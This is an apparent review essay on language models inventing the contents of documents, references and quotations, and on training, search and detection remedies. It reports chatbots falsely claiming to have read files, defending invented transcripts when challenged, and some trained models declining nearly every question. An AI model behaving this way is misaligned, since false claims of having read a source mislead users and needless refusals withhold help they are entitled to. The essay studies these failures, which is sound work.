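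1. The writer pasted a link and asked for an analysis. GPT-4o replied that the essay discussed a 1984 television film of the same name, starring Raúl Juliá, and praised the writer's treatment of it. The essay did not mention the film.
2. The writer objected. GPT-4o apologised for relying on the title, stated that it had now read the real piece, and described an essay about grief, emotional repression and the death of the writer's brother. The writer has never had a brother.
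3. The writer pasted in the full text. GPT-4o then summarised it fairly accurately as an essay about the emptiness of creating things with generative AI.

The link led to an intermediate page that hid the article. In its first reply, GPT-4o cited Wikipedia and YouTube, so it had probably found pages about the film and attributed their subject to the essay. The objection ruled out the film but gave no information about what the essay said. In the second version, GPT-4o seems to have treated "overdrawn" and "memory" as metaphors for unprocessed grief. It also mentioned AI, which was part of the essay's subject. That could have been a lucky guess, or it could have come from earlier conversations, which the writer suspected had influenced the first reply.

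A user who corrects a model may therefore get made-up content that is more personal, along with an assurance that the model has now read the document. In this case, only pasting in the text solved the problem.

Sam Coates (2025) reports in *Can we trust ChatGPT despite it 'hallucinating' answers?* that ChatGPT invented entire transcripts of a politics podcast he co-presents for Sky News. It defended the transcripts when he challenged them and backed down only under sustained pressure. When he asked why such errors occurred, it gave four reasons, including that GPT-4o's fluency makes mistakes look like evasion. Coates was unsure whether to trust this explanation either, and he was right to be cautious, because a model's explanation of its error comes from the same process as the error itself.

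Asking beforehand is not reliable either. In *GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents* (2025), a writer at the University of Virginia asked ChatGPT whether it could read comments in the margins of a Word file. It said yes, but when the writer uploaded a short file with comments about a cat and her toys, it responded with remarks about dogs. Google's Gemini 3 also wrongly said yes, although it seemed to find the comments once the writer complained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said yes and incorporated the comments correctly. The file uploaded successfully in all three cases, so checking the upload alone would not have revealed the failures.

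### References to documents that do not exist

A model can also describe a real document correctly but invent its address. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, found this in June 2024 when it asked ChatGPT for links to well-known investigations by at least ten news publishers. ChatGPT usually named the right publisher, but many of its links led to pages that didn't exist. For an investigation in The Atlantic into pirated books used to train AI, the invented address had the right section, year and month, and keywords close to the real ones. ChatGPT had worked out the address from the story, the reverse of what it did in Willison's example.

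The tax campaigner Richard Murphy had a similar problem with his own blog, Tax Research UK. In June 2025 he asked ChatGPT to find an old post and list ten others on the same theme, with dates and web addresses. Some of the titles did not sound like his. He checked three, and none existed. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that it had generated titles from the theme and his "well-established positions". Those are plausibly the clues it had, but its explanation of its own behaviour is no more reliable than the one Coates received.

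An invented reference can also lead to invented contents. In a 2023 US lawsuit against the airline Avianca, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for cases that supported an argument, and it made several up. According to a summary quoted in Willison's *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the court asked for copies of the decisions, and the lawyers went back to ChatGPT, which wrote them. The New Republic reported that one supposed decision, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", applied a rule from bankruptcy law to an air-travel treaty and relied on an earlier ruling. When it wrote the decision, the model had the case name it had invented and the argument the case needed to support.

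A summer reading list that ran in American newspapers in May 2025 combined both kinds of invention. PEN America recounts that it recommended and described ten non-existent books by real authors. An author's name suggests themes and a style, which give a model plenty of material for a plausible blurb. The freelance writer responsible, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI and not checked the result. Bauder (2025) reports that the company that distributed the list stopped working with him, and that he told the Associated Press he might not recover professionally.

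### The cost to archives and libraries

People who receive invented references often take them to a librarian. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a much-used historical archive, published a warning, *Important notice*, that lists invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even online platforms. Dan Vergano gives two examples in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*: the "Journal of International Relief" and the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository".

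Models sometimes abstain, so the ICRC overstates the problem when it says that chatbots cannot indicate that no information exists. It also asks readers not to assume that it is withholding a record just because they cannot find it. A chatbot's convincing description of a missing file could easily make an archive look secretive.

The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some cite invented books or articles, and others cite unique historical documents. Sarah Falls, who manages the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist. A published book is normally listed in many catalogues, while a letter may exist only in one box. The library plans to ask researchers to say when a reference came from AI, and will probably limit the time its staff spend checking.

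Invented references reach librarians through published research too. In March 2026 Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in scientific publishing, described how a psychologist at Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two references from a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. The psychologist asked the hospital librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite searched for all 14 of the paper's references and found that 12 did not exist. The paper's author, who had used AI tools while drafting, said that she had submitted the wrong version by mistake. She supplied a new list of 21 references, but Retraction Watch could verify only 4 of them. All 25 references on a third list appeared to be real, but the author had not changed any of the paper's claims.

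### Distorted sources in a KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and "agentic AI", meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, later examined its 45 citations:

- 5 accurately pointed to real sources.
- 28 pointed to a real source but had a reworded title, false details or both.
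- 12 were too vague or flawed for GPTZero to determine whether a source existed.

Most of the citations were therefore distorted versions of real ones. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* describes some as totally fake, but the count does not prove that any were, because the 12 doubtful citations could include real sources.

The errors in KPMG's report extended beyond its citations. GPTZero found that about half of the report's claims were false or attributed to the wrong source, and the Financial Times verified the findings, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the newspaper that the report misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

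GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool was "over-complying" with a request for examples of agentic AI in use. Such a request presupposes that examples exist. But GPTZero inferred this explanation from the finished report. Without the original prompts and search results, nobody outside KPMG can tell whether a model misread the sources it cited or never received them.

Invented quotations are a clearer sign that a model has invented a document's contents. In a newsletter, Peter Vandermeersch, a journalism fellow at the publisher Mediahuis, quoted eight people from an issue of Columbia Journalism Review called "Journalism 2050", but none of the quotations appeared in it. A reporter found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts, and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated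 Article* reports that even Ars Technica, which had covered the risks of AI tools for years, retracted an article in 2026 because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented.

### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

Each of these counts comes with a total, but the people who made them already had reason to suspect a problem. Waite checked all 14 references because two were missing. GPTZero uses an automated search to find reports with suspicious citations, so a report with 5 accurate citations out of 45 is not a typical consulting report. The Library of Virginia's 15% is the share of emailed questions that staff attribute to ChatGPT, and only some of those contain an invention.

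Some errors are also more likely to be noticed than others. Patel, Guinzburg, Coates and Murphy all asked about their own work, so they could spot errors that another reader would have accepted. Someone who asks for the stages in a flood warden manual probably hasn't read it, and may never find out that the answer was wrong. Errors in court filings are much more likely to be caught, because opposing lawyers look up the cases. In October 2025 the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, whose analysis Willison quotes, found that in most US cases where someone had filed AI hallucinations, that person had no lawyer. This shows who often suffers the consequences, but not how often chatbots mislead people with legal questions.

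Measuring how often models invent document contents in everyday use would require a sample of conversations in which the model lacked the document, including those nobody thought worth publishing because the model admitted this. Companies have these conversations, but OpenAI's published figures from real use combine many kinds of deception. Outsiders can run their own tests, though companies may dispute whether these resemble ordinary use. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots with prompts that included links to social media posts, OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer interface and supplied links instead of the images or videos. Google objected that the models were out of date.

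The case reports are also out of date. Newer models have replaced every model they name, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and Willison has added a note to his 2023 article to say that it no longer describes ChatGPT. But his method still works on a current assistant. A user can take a web address that the assistant has apparently read, add a few words to it, check that the new address leads nowhere, and ask for a summary.

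## Tests of remedies

A remedy can make a model decline questions it could have answered, and the number of such questions matters as much as the remedy's benefit. Few researchers count them directly. Most report the shares of right, wrong and declined replies, and a fall in the share of right answers gives a rough estimate.

### Training models to abstain

Researchers first tried fine-tuning models to reply "I don't know", as Kang and colleagues did with trivia questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning, a systematic form of this method, for comparison. They asked a model each training question 256 times, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if every reply was wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Across four sets of factual questions, wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 53.1% to 33.5%, but right answers also fell, from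 32.1% to 19.9%. On school mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, and the model declined to answer 91.3% of the time.

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with three rewards: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each training question the model writes a group of replies, another language model grades them, and the software calculates an advantage for each reply:

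advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model replies twice to a question about the Harbour Towns manual, once with an invented property limit and once with "I don't know". The grader gives the invention −1 and the abstention 0. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the invention has an advantage of −1 and the abstention has an advantage of +1. If the grader gave −1 to every reply except a correct answer, both replies would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

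Now suppose the model can sometimes answer the question, and the two replies are a correct answer and "I don't know". The rewards are 1 and 0, so the abstention has an advantage of −1. Whether training reinforces or penalizes "I don't know" therefore depends on what else the model produced, which discourages it from abstaining on everything.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents supplied. All figures are percentages:

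| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

TruthRL gave more right answers than the untrained model, but the fairer comparison is with training on the right-or-wrong reward, which shows what the model could have answered after similar training. Compared with that reward, TruthRL's share of right answers was about 4 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 20 points lower. Averaged over four question sets, right answers were 8 points lower and wrong answers 29 points lower.

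The balance between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones depends on details of the training. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers fell by another 3.6 points, but right answers fell by 6.1. When they graded replies with a simple rule-based grader instead of a language model, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got none right.

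*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied TruthRL's rewards to the same Llama model with different training questions, and the model became much more cautious. The paper calls this problem an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining has a positive advantage in all of these groups, so the model may abstain more and more before it has learned to answer. In one setting, it soon declined every question. Every reply in a group then earned the same reward, so training had no further effect.

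Their method, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group. If any reply in the group is correct, an abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is, it scores 1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a simple right-or-wrong reward instead, so that the model practises answering before it learns to hold back. Gao and colleagues trained on general questions, then tested on biomedical ones:

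| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 55.8 | 43.9 | 0.3 |
| R-Tuning | 27.9 | 6.5 | 65.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 39.0 | 4.0 | 57.0 |
| KARL | 57.7 | 9.5 | 32.8 |

Abstaining carried over to a new subject, but the share of right answers was still 8 points lower with KARL than with the right-or-wrong reward.

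Models that search can also learn to decline too often, because declining takes one step and a good answer may take several searches. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a reward of just 0.05 for declining made one search model decline 99.9% of questions. The researchers got better results by basing each question's reward on how often an earlier version of the model had answered it correctly. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%, and right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

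Each of these methods fixes one balance between caution and helpfulness for every user. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow a target that the user states in the prompt, using the penalties from the threshold scoring rule. Other researchers had tried this earlier, but their model behaved the same at every target. He and colleagues trace this to the division by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the penalty from the advantages. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%, but in a group of one wrong answer and one abstention, the advantages are −1 and +1 at both targets.

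They removed the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. When they raised the target accuracy from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target did control the model's behavior, though accuracy still fell short of the 90% requested. The higher target also led to far fewer right answers. By my arithmetic from these averages, they fell from roughly 55% of all questions to 41%, while wrong answers fell from 26% to 10%.

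Released models differ in the same way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more of the questions it could not answer. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded, were much more cautious than either and declined about half of all questions.

Nearly all of this training used fairly small models and short questions with one right answer. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks, which are closer to a missing file, but none of these methods taught a model to abstain when asked about the contents of a named document.

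### Adding search

In tests by Fan and colleagues, search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, to about 30%. Search works better on short facts. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search can reach 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA.

Retrieved text can also prompt wrong answers where a model would otherwise have abstained. In Wei and colleagues' tests, supplying documents to the untrained Llama model raised right answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. The documents helped a Qwen model more, reducing its wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared four sources of text and found that web search gave the best accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at recognising unanswerable ones. A poor collection with no Wikipedia articles was second best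 for abstention, perhaps because consistently useless results suggest that a question is unanswerable.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested language models on 557 questions after removing the articles that answered them from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The search tool still returned the closest remaining passages. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer only about 1% of the questions. It answered about 41% correctly from memory and about 51% wrongly, although the automatic scoring probably overstates the errors. Across the models tested, 65% of wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

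When a search finds a similarly named document, a model might attribute its contents to the document the user asked about. For example, if the closest match to the Harbour Towns manual is Kent Prepared's handbook, the model might report that the manual tells wardens to cover no more than 25 properties. A user who followed the link would find that number in Kent Prepared's handbook. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake when it attributed the subject of a film to an essay with the same title.

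None of these studies tested a search that finds only a catalogue entry. An entry could confirm that the manual exists and supply its publisher and date, but not its contents. Jung and Gonen observed that an empty results page often helps assistants abstain. Given a catalogue entry instead, a model would have more material for a plausible summary and less reason to decline, so it may well be more likely to invent the contents than if the search had found nothing.

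Chandradevan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an instruction in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence. The other changed the search tool, so that it returned a message that it had found no reliable results. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that the models declined:

| Models | Ordinary search | With the instruction | With the message |
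|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4 | 32.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4 | 17.3 | 3.2 |

The two stronger Claude models mostly answered from memory despite the message. The instruction had more effect on them, but in Opus 5.5 it suppressed more right answers than wrong ones. On one of the two question sets, the model's correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Accuracy did not fall when the index contained the answer. A model with no memory of an obscure manual would have fewer right answers to lose, so the instruction could do less harm in that case.

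Search-R1, a model whose training never rewarded declining to answer, almost never did so. It responded to the message by searching more, and in 72% of the resulting wrong answers its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

The message also depends on the tool detecting its own failure. In the main test the researchers triggered it themselves, because they knew which articles were missing. When a language model judged the search results instead, it triggered the message on 61% and 71% of unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also on 28% and 36% of answerable ones.

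### Requiring a quotation

A developer or user can also require the model to quote a passage before it describes a document. Little evidence shows that this helps. Fan and colleagues required citations in every test, so their results cannot show what difference the requirement made. Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4 often invented quotations from court decisions it had not received, so a request for a quotation can produce another fabrication.

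A quotation is useful mainly because someone can check it. Software can easily test whether the quoted words appear in a source, but it is harder to judge whether they support the claim. Fan and colleagues' two human checkers agreed on that judgment for 92.5% of claims. An automated checker that read full texts agreed with the humans 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an older one that read only search excerpts.

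### Comparing repeated answers

If a model has no information about a document, its answers may change each time someone asks. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this inconsistency to detect invented references. They asked each of six models for 1,000 titles on computer science topics and treated a title as invented if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented.

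They then asked the same model who wrote each work, in three separate sessions, and had it estimate how much the three lists of authors overlapped. For comparison, they asked ten times whether the work existed and calculated the share of yes answers. They scored both methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, asking about authors scored 0.878 and the best question about existence scored 0.887. Asking about authors worked better than asking about existence for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the methods worked best for all six models.

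Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, extends the idea to other questions. The software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures the spread. In its simplest form, where p is the share of answers in each group:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose we ask a model ten times how many properties each Harbour Towns warden should cover. Four answers mean 25, three mean 30, two mean 20 and one means 50. The entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.28. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30. The spread is a good reason to distrust the model's answers.

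Now suppose we ask the model ten times for the manual's first stage, and all ten answers mean "preparation" in slightly different words. The answers form one group, so the entropy is zero. The model has no more information about the first stage than about the property limit, but the domain prior favours one answer so strongly that the guess never varies.

Agrawal and colleagues found the same weakness. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, all three times it was asked who wrote it, named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also wrongly flag a real work if the model cannot recall its authors.

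*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated wrong answers that varied from those that kept the same meaning in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores on repeated errors are almost inevitable, since the researchers selected those errors for their consistency. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so this kind of check may miss a growing share of errors as models get larger.

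Confidence can be misleading even when a model is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that models had answered correctly six times out of six, then added background, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers excluded questions the models could not answer, so the figures do not apply directly to a manual the model does not know, but they show that a threshold strict enough to catch such errors would also reject correct answers given with less certainty.

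### Detectors that use internal activity

A probe is a small network trained to predict from a model's internal numbers whether its answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues trained probes on trivia or science questions, then tested them on the same set and on the other one. The table gives the range of AUC scores across four models:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
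| Probe, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on two models, other question set | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The probes transferred fairly well between trivia and science questions for varying errors, but less well for repeated ones. The two kinds of question are quite similar, and summarizing a manual would be a much bigger change. Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors resemble correct recall inside a model, which may help explain why repeated errors are harder to detect.

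Adding a probe on a second model helped because different models seldom repeat the same error. When Qwen 2.5 14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. But models agree much more often when choosing between options for an invented concept, so a second model may help less with predictable contents such as chapter headings. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial assistants do not have.

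### What a user can do in one conversation

Supplying the document's text is the most direct remedy. In the RepLiQA tests, it also made models more likely to abstain when the document did not answer the question. If the text is unavailable, turning on search helps on average, but the user should open the source and check that it is the right document.

Some prompt wordings also reduce invention. Jung and Gonen's models hallucinated about half as often when asked whether something existed as when asked what it meant, though a "yes" is not reliable evidence that it exists. Telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence made them decline more often, at least when the instruction was in the system prompt. Asking for a best guess has the opposite effect, as it did with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Stating a required level of confidence may achieve little,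 because in He and colleagues' tests it barely changed the behaviour of models that had not received the researchers' special training.

Agrawal and colleagues used a separate session for each attempt at a question. When a question is repeated in the same chat, the first answer is part of the context, and the model can copy it. A user who wants to compare answers therefore needs a new chat for each attempt.
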